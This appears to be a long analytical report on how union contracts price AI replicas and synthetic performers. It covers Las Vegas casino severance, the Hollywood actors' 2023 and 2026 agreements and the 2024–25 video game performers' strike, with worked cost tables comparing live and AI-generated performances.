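Union members vote on a contract and may give up things that matter more to people who can't vote. In Brazil, total employment held steady, but the shift towards graduates left fewer openings for applicants with less education, who had no part in the talks.

Derenoncourt, Gerard and colleagues (2026) found that unions that win large pay gains narrow the pay gap between more and less educated workers, whereas the average union widens it. They also found that after a nationwide right-to-work law let workers stop paying union fees, their support for the unions with large pay gains fell where some groups had gained much more than others. A union that accepts a smaller raise for everyone in exchange for one group's rights could face the same reaction, for example if game actors with only a few lines felt they had given up pay to secure replica rights for those in recurring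 roles.

Union members don't always protect themselves at the expense of new hires. The rights that the Canadian Auto Workers won in 2008 included a ban on two-tier contracts, which pay new hires less than existing staff for the same work. Members went without a raise partly to protect future hires, but also to protect themselves, because lower-paid new hires give an employer a motive to replace existing staff.

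### A price on replacement in Las Vegas

Some unions have negotiated payments for workers who are replaced. In late 2023 the Culinary Workers Union, which represents casino staff in Las Vegas, won severance pay of $2,000 per year worked for employees whose roles disappear because of "technology or AI", according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

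If a machine saved a casino $15,000 a year for each job it replaced, severance pay would delay when the machine paid for itself. The length of the delay would depend on which worker the machine replaced.

| Job the machine replaces | Severance | Added delay before the machine pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with 25 years' service | $50,000 | 40 months |
| Employee with 10 years' service | $20,000 | 16 months |
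| Employee with 1 year's service | $2,000 | Under 2 months |
| Vacant post | None | None |

The casino's owners pay severance if they replace long-serving staff. They can avoid this by waiting for people to leave and filling the vacant posts with machines, but then the people who would have applied for those jobs lose out. Guests would pay little, since severance is a fixed cost, like an actor's fee.

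Members may already have paid part of the cost by accepting a smaller raise. If one role in fifty disappeared each year and the average employee had worked ten years, the clause would cost the casino about $400 per employee a year. This works like an insurance premium, and employees who value the insurance could end up paying for it through lower wages, as with the mandated maternity benefits of the 1970s. A worker close to retirement would get much more for that premium than a new hire.

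A producer can avoid a replica fee by using an invented voice, but the casino severance clause applies whichever machine or program replaces the worker. However, severance is a single payment that adds nothing to the cost of running the machine afterward, while a replica fee is due again with each new use. Severance also depends on proving that technology caused the job loss, which an employer can dispute by blaming a renovation or a drop in business. It would be hard to apply to acting, because most performers work for one production at a time and never build up years of service.

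Under the 2023 contract between UPS and the Teamsters, the union that represents its drivers, the company must give notice of technological changes, and union members will do any new work that a change creates in place of their old jobs. Members get no cash from the new-work clause, but they get jobs that might otherwise have gone to outside technicians, so outsiders bear some of the cost.

### How common technology clauses are

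Few workers have anything as specific as the Las Vegas clause, but no survey has counted them. The closest evidence is in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). In January and February 2025, Hertel-Fernandez and the polling firm YouGov asked 1,634 American union members whether their contracts limited electronic monitoring and automated tools for tracking workers. They did not ask about replacement.

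About 38% reported at least one such clause. The most common type required the employer to tell workers before introducing the tools, and the rarest gave workers access to the data. Nearly half of the members did not know enough about their contract to answer, so the true share could be well above 38%, or lower if some members guessed.

Clauses were most common in finance and information, construction, the postal service, transport and protective services, and least common in education and retail. The industries where they were most common were not those where American workers in general report the most monitoring. Some unions may have won the clauses where employers had little use for the tools and so asked for little in return.

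Many members could not answer. In Summers's model, workers who have never heard of a clause can't value it, so they have no reason to accept lower pay for it. Arold and colleagues note that workers often learn of a right only when a dispute arises over it. But union negotiators make the trade for all members, so members can pay for a right through a smaller raise without knowing they have it.

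## Film and television: the 2023 and 2026 actors' contracts

In the spring of 2026, the Hollywood unions for actors, writers and directors each reached a new four-year agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the large studios and streaming services. Only the actors' contract sets prices for AI copies of its members, so comparing the deals gives a rough test of whether the actors gave up pay for that protection. The test requires a rough estimate of what the AI terms cost a studio, and many of those terms date from 2023.

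### Paying for the days a replica replaces

When a producer uses an actor's digital replica in the film it hired the actor for, the 2023 contract requires it to pay as if the actor had done the work in person. The producer estimates in good faith how many days the scenes would have taken in person. For each day, it pays the actor's daily rate or the minimum for a day performer, whichever is higher, and it later pays the residuals that in-person work would have earned, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*.

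The formula can make the replica more expensive than the actor. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) lists the minimum since July 2026 as $1,283 a day or $4,456 a week. An actor on the weekly minimum earns about $891 a day over a five-day week, while a replica day that the weekly pay doesn't cover costs $1,283, or 44% more.

The producer owes nothing extra for a replica's work if the actor's existing fee would have covered the same work in person. SAG-AFTRA gives the example of an actor with a major role in a one-hour television show who works three days in person while a replica does the equivalent of three more. The minimum fee for such a role, $11,290 an episode, already covers eight days. Actors on Schedule F, the terms for performers who receive a large flat fee for a film, get no further payment either. The formula therefore mostly helps actors who work by the day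 or week. Better-paid actors have to ask for more money in advance if they expect a replica to do some of their work.

Producers must also describe how they will use the replica and get the actor's separate signature. According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, a producer may still refuse to hire someone who won't agree. The right to refuse a replica at hiring therefore amounts to the right to turn down the job, which actors already had. However, they now get at least 48 hours' notice of a scan or are told about it when they are hired.

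Actors have more power over the use of their replicas in later films. The producer must ask for consent at the time of the new use and can't make it a condition of the first job, except for identified projects, such as a trilogy, that also employ the actor. By then the audience may know the actor's face, and the producer can't simply cast someone more willing. The producer must also pay at least the day performer rate for the later use. The 2023 contract set no minimum for an independently created replica, which gave producers a financial reason to license one from outside.

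### What changed in 2026

The 2026 contract closed that gap by making the day rate the minimum for outside replicas too. It also addressed replicas that producers can now build from footage they shot for the film, without scanning anyone. The 2023 rules described an employment-based replica as one that the actor had helped to create, so a producer might have argued that the pay formula didn't cover a copy made from footage. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the new terms make clear that it does.

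Another clause lets producers digitally alter a finished performance without new consent if the changes stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the old wording, a producer could have rewritten the script after the shoot and treated the new lines as scripted. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day of performing the scene.

Performers got much less on AI training. If a studio is paid for licensing its films to an outside company to train a generative AI system that will be sold to the public, it must notify the union and discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The contract does not guarantee performers a share of the money. The clause also does not cover systems that a studio trains for its own use.

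### The Tilly tax and what replaced it

The 2023 contract required only that producers notify the union before using a synthetic performer and bargain over payment or other terms. The "Tilly tax" would have put a fee on each synthetic role, but two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter. Studios have long avoided writing rules for technology they haven't yet used, which contributed to the deadlock over AI that led to the 2023 strike.

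The test that replaced it, "significant additional value", requires the producer to compare the synthetic performer with a digital replica as well as a live actor. The contract also sets a schedule for notice and bargaining. If the talks fail, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages.

The comparison with replicas matters most when a producer argues that a scene is too dangerous for a human. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the union would then ask why a replica of a member couldn't do it, since replicas and synthetic performers have nearly the same capabilities. That argument would often rule out the synthetic performer without creating any live work. The member whose replica performs the scene would be paid, but a make-up artist or driver would get nothing.

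### A three-day role priced each way

Suppose a small film role takes three shooting days and the actor works at the minimum rate. The assumed costs are $300 a day for a live actor's travel, make-up and wardrobe, and $150 a day for generating the performance by software. The example leaves out residuals and benefit contributions, which a producer owes for live actors and replicas but not for synthetic performers.

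| How the producer fills the role | Performer's pay | Other costs | Total | Saving against a live actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live actor | $3,849 | $900 | $4,749 | None |
| Replica of an actor on the film, built from its footage | $3,849 | $450 | $4,299 | $450 |
| The same, with a separate day for a scan | $5,132 | $450 | $5,582 | −$833 |
| Outside replica, 2023 terms, actor accepts $500 | $500 | $450 | $950 | $3,799 |
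| Outside replica, 2026 terms, one day rate for the role | $1,283 | $450 | $1,733 | $3,016 |
| Outside replica, 2026 terms, a day rate for each day | $3,849 | $450 | $4,299 | $450 |
| Synthetic, 2026 terms, before the cost of bargaining | $0 | $450 | $450 | $4,299 |
| Synthetic, with a Tilly tax | $3,849, paid to a fund | $450 | $4,299 | $450 |

The outside replica has two rows for 2026 because the agents' summary is unclear about whether the minimum of one day's pay covers the whole role or each day. It gives the day rate as the minimum "for use" of the replica, without the estimate of shooting days that applies to replicas made on the film. The producer keeps about 80% of the saving it had under the old terms if one day's pay covers the whole role, but almost none of it if the minimum applies to each day. An actor licensing a replica for a long role should therefore agree on the number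 of days in writing.

Whether a synthetic performer saves a studio money depends on the cost of the required procedure. If notice, bargaining and legal advice cost $20,000, using a synthetic for a single three-day role would save only $4,299 of that. Five such roles would save $21,495, just enough to pay for the procedure if one round of talks could cover them all. The clause therefore deters occasional use more than it deters replacing much of a cast, although the union would probably resist a large plan more.

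Damages can have the same effect as the Tilly tax. If an arbitrator awards $7,698, twice the actor's pay, and the studio expects to lose half its cases, its expected cost is $3,849, the same as the tax. If it expects to lose one case in five, the award would have to be five times the pay to match the tax. Nobody can estimate these odds until an arbitrator has decided what "significant additional value" means. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the uncertainty "is itself a deterrent".

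The largest possible saving, which is not in the table, comes from cutting shooting days, each of which employs a whole crew. On a film where a shooting day costs $150,000, a replica that makes one day unnecessary saves far more than any fee in the contract. The actor is still paid for that day, but the crew isn't.

### Looking for a trade between pay and AI terms

The actors' minimum pay rises 3% in each of the four years. According to the Writers Guild of America's (WGA) summary, the writers' deal raises most minimums by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three. The writers' new AI term only requires studios to notify the union when they license scripts for training, and to discuss the licence on request. The actors got stronger AI terms and larger raises. If they had accepted lower wages in exchange for those terms, their raises might have been smaller than the writers'.

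Much of the writers' gain went into health insurance, however, because their fund was in trouble. Employers' health contributions rise from 13% of writers' pay to 16.75%, and a quarter of a percentage point of that comes from the parental leave fund. The actors won one more percentage point each for health and pensions, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The table combines pay and benefits. It assumes that employers previously paid contributions worth 20% of actors' earnings, but any figure between 15% and 25% gives a similar result.

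| Per $100 of minimum pay under the old contract | Actors | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay in the fourth year | $112.55 | $110.91 |
| Health, pension and leave contributions before | $20.00 | $24.75 |
| The same contributions in the fourth year | $24.76 | $31.33 |
| Employer's total cost before | $120.00 | $124.75 |
| Employer's total cost in the fourth year | $137.31 | $142.24 |
| Rise | 14.4% | 14.0% |

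The two packages cost the studios almost the same amount, not counting the actors' AI terms, which were additional. Both unions also won higher streaming residuals, which the table excludes. Members of both will pay more for health cover. Writers will pay new monthly premiums, and the most a person can pay out of pocket in a year will rise from $1,000 to $2,500.

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) settled last. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports a 24% increase in contributions to the guild's health plan. Members will also face higher costs, which the plan's trustees have yet to set. The AI terms mostly protect the director's authority. The Miami Herald reports that directors must oversee any footage that AI creates, studios must give notice of training licences, and employers will fund a programme to improve directors' AI skills. The DGA (2026) listed its priorities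 as the health plan, jobs and security as AI spreads, so like the writers it used much of its bargaining strength on insurance.

The comparison shows no sign that actors gave up wages for their AI terms, but it could easily miss such a trade. If the AI terms cost a studio 0.1% of payroll, a wage reduction of that size would be too small to detect given the 0.4-point gap between the actors and the writers. That gap depends on details such as which minimums each union counts. The unions also had different needs and bargaining power, and the employers may have decided on roughly one package for everyone before they discussed AI. The writers settled while the actors' talks were paused, so the actors knew what the studios would pay.

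The contracts set only minimum pay. An actor who earns well above the minimum could be paying for replica rights through a lower negotiated fee, as some of the women in the maternity studies paid for insurance through lower wages. The union's wage tables would not show this.

After the 2023 strike, the actors won their first AI terms along with minimum pay raises of 7%, 4% and 3.5%, which compound to 15.2% over three years. DLA Piper reported that the union valued the new wages and benefit funding at more than a billion dollars. Brazilian unions that became stronger also won higher pay and better terms together. In 2026, the actors' annual raises fell to 3% while the AI terms improved again. TheWrap describes 3% as a return to the usual raise, and the actors didn't strike that year, so the smaller raises may not have been a concession made in exchange for the new terms.

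Members may instead have given up the chance to renegotiate sooner. The studios proposed a four-year contract in place of the usual three for stability. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union agreed only once the employers had made the extra year worthwhile. The writers and directors also accepted four years, so the extra year can't have been a concession for the actors' AI terms alone. It matters more to actors, though, because they can't strike for better terms until the middle of 2030, however good synthetics become before then. If the software improves quickly, the fourth year could turn out to be their biggest concession.

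### Voice actors in television animation

Animation is a second test. A cloned voice can replace a cartoon actor more easily than a copied face can replace a screen actor, so AI terms should cost the studios more in animation, and any wage offset should be larger. The animation contracts that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in October 2026 raise pay by 12.6% over four years, according to Ray (2026), *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. That is 3% a year, the same as in live-action work.

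The TV animation contracts include the AI improvements from the live-action deal and keep the 2024 provisions written for animation. They also raise residuals by an average of 5% when programmes move to subscription streaming, and add one percentage point of pay for health cover and, from 2028, another for pensions (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

Negotiators would have arrived at equal raises if they had simply copied the spring settlement. The equal raises count against the idea that the studios priced the AI terms separately for each group of actors. They don't show that the AI terms were free, because voice actors may have had to accept the live-action settlement even if their own work was worth a different one.

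### Background actors and stunt performers

Background actors, who fill crowds and streets without speaking, have weaker pay protection than actors with lines. Their pay for the day of the scan also covers any use of the replica in the same film. Using the replica in another film requires at least one day's background pay, now $231. A producer who gives a replica a principal role must pay principal rates, so a background actor whose replica speaks lines for a day is owed $1,283 instead of $231.

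The contract covers a set number of background actors on a production, and its main protection is that producers must fill those places with humans before they use replicas. Producers also can't scan someone for a day to avoid hiring that person for the week a scene needs.

The contract does little to protect extras beyond the covered number. Suppose a stadium scene needs 500 people and the contract covers 80, who are paid a total of $18,480 a day. The producer might have hired non-union extras for the other 420 places at $150 each, or $63,000 a day. If it fills those places with digital copies of the 80 instead, it owes no extra fee, and only the non-union extras lose work. Studios could already fill stadiums with computer graphics, so the rule didn't create this risk, but it does determine who is exposed to it.

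LAist reported during the 2023 ratification debate that Passoja, who had doubts about the deal, was particularly worried about stunt performers and actors who play non-human characters. The contract's definition of a synthetic supports the second concern because it covers only figures that give the clear impression of being human. An AI-generated alien isn't a synthetic, even though an actor in a motion-capture suit might once have played the part.

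For stunts, the 2023 contract lets producers digitally alter a performance without new consent wherever the contract allows a double. A producer may also argue that a replica of the lead can do a fall, and the union's own reasoning about synthetics and dangerous scenes would support this. In that case the lead consents and may be paid, but the stunt performer, whose minimum is also $1,283 a day, loses the booking. Both belong to the same union, so some members can bear part of the cost of favouring replicas over synthetics while others receive the fee.

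### Dubbing actors abroad

Under the 2023 contract, a studio may use a replica of an actor's voice to produce a German or Spanish version without the actor's consent. Studios will need consent for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027. Earlier ones stay under the old rule, so a streaming service can keep dubbing much of its catalogue without asking.

The new right belongs to the actor on screen. A dubbing actor in Berlin benefits only if the on-screen actor refuses an AI dub or asks for so much that the studio prefers a human. Suppose a human dub of a role costs $3,000 and an AI version in the on-screen actor's voice costs $300. The on-screen actor can charge up to $2,700 before the human dub becomes cheaper. At any lower price, the studio pays the American actor and the German one gets no work. An on-screen actor who likes being heard in German in their own voice has no financial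 reason to consider the dubbing actor.

An AI voice that doesn't imitate the actor is a cheaper option for the studio. Such a voice isn't a replica of the person on screen, and it doesn't seem to count as a synthetic, because the producer has hired a human for the role. If that voice costs $500, including whatever the studio loses because audiences like it less, the original actor can charge no more than $200 for a replica. Dubbing actors then lose the work whether or not Hollywood actors consent. Rules in their own countries, or contracts with their own studios, would protect them more than the American clause.

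The clause may have a larger effect where viewers care about a particular dubbing voice. German audiences hear the same actor dub a given star over many films, so a studio that replaced a familiar voice would risk complaints. Only established dubbing actors have this advantage, because newcomers in small parts have no such following.

### Crews and production moved elsewhere

The studios worked under the same actors' AI terms throughout 2024 and 2025, so those terms can't explain the 16% fall in Los Angeles filming between the two years unless producers took more than a year to react to them. The after-effects of the 2023 strikes and cuts in studio spending are more likely causes.

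The amounts also make AI terms an unlikely reason to move production abroad. Suppose an episode of a drama spends $4 million that qualifies for a 25% tax credit abroad, worth $1 million. If the actors' contract made the producer pay full live rates for 20 three-day roles that synthetic performers would otherwise have filled at no cost, the extra pay would be $76,980, less than a tenth of the credit. A producer willing to move to save that amount would already have moved for the credit.

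Producers can't fully avoid the contract by filming abroad either. American actors who travel with the production remain covered, and the 2026 terms include provisions for shooting outside the United States, such as rules on swapping American holidays for local ones and on relocation allowances. Only roles cast locally fall outside the contract. British performers have since won their own consent rules, so producers now avoid less by filming in Britain, a common destination for American productions.

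Companies' other decisions probably matter more for jobs. *SAG-AFTRA National Leadership*, a petition from union members against the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros., blames consolidation for the shortage of work. It claims that Disney's output of cinema films fell 44% after it bought Fox, and that Warner Bros. Discovery released 11 films in 2023 after promising 16, and 9 in 2024 after promising more than 20. The latter company's output fell 18% between those two years. The petition reports a 55% reduction, but that is the shortfall from the 2024 promise. The figures come from campaigners and cover only cinema releases, though they are some evidence of a cause unrelated to AI.

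The WGA attributes part of the strain on its health fund to a contraction that has cut the number of jobs. Christopher Nolan, the president of the directors' union, also cited contraction when he recommended the directors' deal. Neither union charges studios a fee for AI copies of its members, so the slump extends well beyond the actors whose work the replica fees cover. The actors' contract may still have contributed to the writers' and directors' losses, since they also lose work when a studio cancels a series because of its actors' costs.

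Los Angeles filming fell further in the third quarter of 2026, the first under the new contract, but this is also weak evidence that the contract moved production, because most productions that shot in those months had chosen their locations earlier. A longer record could show whether the new terms had an effect. A better test would compare productions with many small roles, where digital replicas and synthetic performers are most useful, with productions that have few, because both kinds face the same tax credits and spending cuts.

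The AI terms will most likely help crews slightly, because making synthetic performers harder to use keeps a few more scenes in front of a camera. A studio that only wants to save on wages has less reason to use a replica that costs as much as a live actor, but the replica can still eliminate a shooting day that the crew depends on.

### How the clauses have been used, and what each side thinks

By early December 2026, no dispute over a synthetic actor seemed to have become public. In May, the studio sources who spoke to TheWrap still described synthetic actors in their productions as hypothetical. The clause probably costs the studios very little for now, which is one reason they could agree to it without demanding much in return. They gave up an option whose value depends on how good and how popular synthetic actors become before 2030.

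Replicas may be in wider use, but actors consent to them in private contracts. However, studios owe health and pension contributions on replica work too, so if they reported that pay separately, the plans' administrators could count how many actors receive it and how much. This would show whether pay under the formula mostly goes to performers who lose days of work or mostly adds to the income of people who would have worked anyway.

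SAG-AFTRA presents the terms as guardrails. Its leaders argue that a ban was never available, partly because federal labour law limits the subjects that employers must bargain over, and partly because the union can't control companies with which it has no contract. They also point out that without the 2023 language, studios could have replaced actors with synthetic performers without telling anyone. The studios stress predictability, and after the last deal AMPTP (2026) praised the agreements for "supporting greater stability across the entertainment business".

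Critics within the industry have mostly objected that the terms are too loose. Some union members on the 2023 picket lines demanded a complete ban on AI, and many wanted to stop studios from training AI on their work. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, Aaron-Stelluto asked whether the contract's requirement of a "reasonably specific description" of each use would let a studio change the purpose of a replica later. The union says that an arbitrator would read "reasonably specific" to mean specific, and that a studio must ask again if the use changes.

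The contract votes are only a rough measure of how members felt about AI, because each ballot covered pay, pensions and AI together. In 2023, 78% of those who voted approved the deal. In 2026 the opposition fell to 8.58%, but only 19.25% of members returned a ballot, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Fewer than 18% of eligible members therefore voted for the 2026 contract. Members who had stopped finding work may also have stopped voting.

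## Video games: the 2024–25 strike and the contract that ended it

Film and television actors went on strike for about four months in 2023 over pay, streaming and AI. Video game performers stopped work for nearly eleven months, from 26 July 2024, and AI was the main issue still unsettled. Many of them probably lost more income during the strike than they will lose from any later cut in their fees.

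SAG-AFTRA's contract with the large game companies, the Interactive Media Agreement, was due to expire in November 2022. Talks began in October 2022, and in September 2023 members authorised a strike with 98.32% in favour, according to Anime News Network. The companies included Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two and Warner Bros. Games, as well as recording firms such as Formosa Interactive that hire actors for other publishers. When the strike began, the union said the two sides had agreed on many issues, but the employers would not promise AI protection to every performer under the contract. Members ratified the deal that ended the strike on 9 July 2025 with 95.04% in favour, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025).

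### What the two sides disagreed about

In the proposals SAG-AFTRA published in March 2025, both sides agreed on the price of generated lines, a session fee for every 300. They still disagreed about which replicas the rules covered and what a company owed for a character that speaks without a script.

| Issue | Union, March 2025 | Employers, March 2025 | Final contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character that generates speech during play | 5 times scale per game per year | 5 times scale once, also covering unlimited other dialogue | At least 7.5 times scale |
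| Replica made by prompting an AI system with a performer's name | Consent and at least scale | Consent and free bargaining | Consent and free bargaining, but 7.5 times scale if it generates speech during play |
| How to tell whose replica it is | Work contracts and similar records | The result must be "objectively identifiable" as the performer | As the employers proposed |
| Reports on use | Details to the performer and the union | Reasonable efforts, on request | A report to the performer within 90 days of release |
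| Consent during a strike | Suspended | Suspended only for struck games, and not for speech generated during play | Performers can suspend it, except for speech generators already in a game |

The contract uses "real-time generation" to mean speech that a replica generates during play. The union wanted a yearly fee for it because some online games run for a decade, and it calculated that the employers' single payment would be worth about $500 a year over that time. The employers' 9 May offer, reproduced in SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), raised the payment to 7.5 times scale but still paid it only once per game. On the union's terms, employers would have owed 50 times scale for a game that ran for ten years.

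The May offer set no minimum pay for replicas built from outside recordings, even for real-time use. The final contract sets one, and it also applies its stricter replica rules if the company used more than a trivial amount of union-covered material to make the replica. The last month of the strike therefore seems to have won minimum pay for performers when companies get around the main rules by using outside recordings.

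Movement performers' recorded motions animate game characters, but the union reported that employers did not regard this work as performance. The contract now gives these performers a "secondary performance payment" when a company uses their recorded movements in another game. In the May offer, the payment was 125% of scale for each session, which would bring the total cost of a session at late-2026 rates to about $2,630. The company pays only once, so if it used the movements in five later games, the extra payment would come to about $290 a game.

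The union did not try to restrict characters that AI generates without copying anyone. In return, it asked only for a list of them for each game, so that it could see how they affected hiring. The employers' May offer included neither a fee nor a list. These proposals included no equivalent of the film contract's later test of "significant additional value".

### Where consent applies

Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that a company appears to need an actor's consent for a copy only if people can recognise the actor in the result. The union had warned about this, because its members mostly play characters who do not look or sound like them. A company might therefore use an actor's recordings to build a troll's voice and owe the actor nothing if nobody can tell whose voice it was.

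According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a company usually can't get an actor's consent to use a replica in later games when it first hires the actor, and the same is true for later films. Slator notes an exception for planned franchises, which include the roles where a replica is worth the most. An actor hired for the first of three planned games may have to decide on consent for all three before anyone knows whether the character will be popular. The May offer still required the two sides to agree on the pay for each game.

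Two more exceptions weaken the right to refuse. A company may use an actor's replica for temporary dialogue during development without asking, if the actor has already worked on that franchise. It also needs no new consent to use a replica from a third party the actor has authorised, such as a voice licensing platform.

The enforcement terms also weaken an actor's power to refuse a replica. Both sides' drafts limited the arbitrator to awarding money, so an actor who proved that a company had used a replica without consent could win damages but couldn't have the voice removed from the game.

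### A voiced role at 2026 rates

The minimum for a four-hour voice session was $956.75 under the old contract (SAG-AFTRA 2020). The new contract raised it by 15.17% on ratification, with further 3% raises in November 2025, 2026 and 2027. The November 2026 raise brings it to about $1,169. Employers pay 17.5% on top for health and retirement.

Video game performers receive no residuals. Instead, they earn a bonus for each session they work on a game, up to a total of $2,140 for ten sessions, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table*. A replica's work counts towards the bonus as if the actor had recorded it, and the actor earns the maximum for a character with real-time speech.

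The table shows the employer's total cost for an actor on minimum pay, including bonuses and benefit contributions. It assumes that an actor records 300 lines in a session unless the table gives another figure, and that the one-hour rate for a single voice rose in line with the other rates.

| Role | Recorded live | Generated by a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper, 50 lines, one-hour session | $770 | $1,460 |
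| Companion, 600 lines | $2,980 | $2,980 |
| Hero, 3,000 lines | $16,250 | $16,250 |
| Hero, 3,000 lines at 150 lines a session | $29,990 | $16,250 |
| Character that talks freely with players | Not possible | $12,820 |

The shopkeeper's replica costs almost twice as much as the actor because the company owes a full fee even for part of a 300-line block. For the companion and the hero, the performer's pay is the same either way, and the company saves only on the studio, the engineer, the director and the scheduling. Using a replica lowers the performer's pay when live recording would be slow. Recording is usually slow because the scene is difficult, so the contract makes replicas cheapest, relative to live recording, for the performances they are likely to do worst.

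Large casts of minor characters are the exception. The fee depends on how many lines a replica speaks in the whole game, so a company could spread 300 lines over six shopkeepers and pay one fee. That would cost about half as much as recording one actor in all six parts. The company would owe the fee only if the shopkeepers sounded like the actor.

A company pays the same fee for a character that generates speech in real time whether the character speaks a hundred lines or a million, as the union pointed out in March. The same money would pay for 2,250 lines generated in advance, so any company that expects to use more than that has a reason to choose real-time speech. The publisher also has no additional fee to recover when people play for longer.

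The ordinary fee is about $3.90 a line before bonuses and contributions. Companies owe no fee for an invented voice, so the option of using software that the contract doesn't cover probably limits what performers can collect. A company will pay the $3.90 when players expect a particular actor's voice, as they would for a returning hero.

### Could players notice the price?

Court documents made public in 2023 showed that Sony spent about $220 million developing *The Last of Us Part II*. At late-2026 minimum rates, hiring 100 voice actors for ten sessions each, enough to record 300,000 lines, would cost about $1.6 million, or 0.7% of that budget. Stars earn much more than the minimum, but even with a few fees of several hundred thousand dollars, the cast would cost a few per cent of the budget.

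The same cast would have cost about $266,000 less under the old rates. If the publisher also generated 60,000 lines with replicas, it would owe roughly another $275,000 in fees and contributions. Spread over five million copies, the two amounts total 11 cents a copy. Some publishers tried raising their price from $70 to $80 in 2025, an increase about 90 times as large.

Performers' pay is a fixed cost, so the contract is very unlikely to raise the price of a big game. The company's owners bear nearly all of the contract's cost unless the company records fewer lines.

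Performers can take up a large share of a small developer's budget. Sixty sessions at the 2025 minimum of $1,102 would cost 11% of a $600,000 budget, before benefits. The developer is more likely to drop the voices or use software instead than to raise the price of the game.

### Whether performers gave up pay

The companies' spokesperson described the deal as "historic wage increases of over 24%", according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. The 24% is about the sum of the four rises, which compound to 25.9%. The first rise did little more than catch up with inflation. The minimum had last risen in November 2021, and American consumer prices had gone up about 16% by the time members ratified the deal.

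The 15.17% figure also seems to come from another contract. The three rises that film actors won after their 2023 strike compound to 15.17%, and game performers later received the same increase in one step. If the game companies simply adopted the film settlement, they didn't base the pay rise on what the AI terms for games would cost them, and there is no reason to expect that they lowered it to offset that cost.

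The contracts that the union signed with other studios during the strike support the same conclusion. They raised the minimum by 7% and then 7.64%, which also compounds to 15.17%, and included AI terms that the union had written. Companies that accepted the union's AI terms therefore paid the same minimum, $1,102, as companies that had bargained those terms down. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the union also set the wages in those contracts, and studios could only sign or go without union actors.

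As in film, none of this rules out lower fees for actors who earn more than the minimum.

### Who paid during the strike

Performers were the first to lose income. The strike barred members from acting or singing for the struck companies and from authorising the use of their voices. An actor who would otherwise have worked two sessions a month at the old minimum gave up about 21 sessions, worth $20,100. Earning that back at late-2026 rates would take 17 replica fees, which means more than 5,000 generated lines or more than two characters with real-time speech, and few actors will have either soon.

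That is closer to an upper limit than an average, because companies postponed some recordings until after the strike, and members could work for any studio that had signed one of the union's other contracts. But some actors lost roles permanently, and a role in a long-running game can be worth far more than ten months of sessions.

The best-known losses came in *Zenless Zone Zero*, a game by the Chinese company miHoYo that was not formally struck. Some of its English-speaking actors still chose not to record without the union's AI protections. In spring 2025 two of them, Emeri Chase and Nicholas Thurkettle, said that the game's makers had recast their roles because the two had withheld their work, and that they learned of the change when the public did. If their account of the reason is right, the number of jobs stayed the same and the income moved to their replacements, so the cost fell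 entirely on the performers who had tried to gain a protection.

Players missed out on content during the strike. Riot Games released new character outfits for *League of Legends* without new voice lines, and the director Hideo Kojima's game *OD* was delayed, according to the International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*. If an outfit sells at the usual price with fewer voice lines, that is a small hidden price rise. Other games released updates in which English-speaking characters had subtitles but no voices.

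Performers outside the union probably gained some work, because publishers could hire non-union Americans or record in London, where the strike did not bind British actors. Equity, the British actors' union, could not lawfully call a sympathy strike, because British law does not protect strikes in support of workers at another company. How much work moved is unknown, because the striking union's figures count contracts. Measuring the shift would require the number of sessions that union and non-union actors recorded for comparable games before, during and after the strike.

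The gain for newly hired actors may also be temporary. A non-union actor who took a role during the strike is owed no contractual fee if the company later copies their voice. The rule on outside replicas protects only performers who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years.

### Cheaper contracts for work the union did not cover

During the strike, the union offered contracts to nearly every company it wasn't striking against. Its interim agreement let a studio hire members immediately if it accepted the union's AI terms. Lightspeed L.A., the developer of *Last Sentinel*, signed early, and by autumn 2024 the union had signed more than 120 contracts with AI protections, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Game-Makers Eagerly Sign on to Agreements*. These contracts reduced the strike's cost to members and let the struck companies' competitors hire the actors those companies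 had lost.

The union sets lower rates for smaller games. SAG-AFTRA's *Tiered Budget Independent Interactive Media Agreement 2025 Rate Sheet* (2025) lists four session rates, from $363.75 to $881.50, for games with budgets between $250,000 and $30 million. The developer with a $600,000 budget would pay 3.6% of it for sixty sessions instead of 11%, but would still have to accept the rules on consent and payment for replicas.

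The discount is a bet that lower rates will bring in more union work. If the developer of a game in the second-highest tier would have hired union actors at full scale anyway, the actors lose $375 a session. For members as a group to come out ahead in that tier, the lower rate has to bring in at least 52% more sessions. In the lowest tier, it has to triple them. The union's leaders expect the extra work to come from developers who now hire outside the union. In *New Tiered Agreement Opens Up Possibilities for Game Developers and Performers*, the letter that introduced the contract, Crabtree-Ireland and Elmaleh asked members to tell independent developers about it and so "turn a non-union job into covered work".

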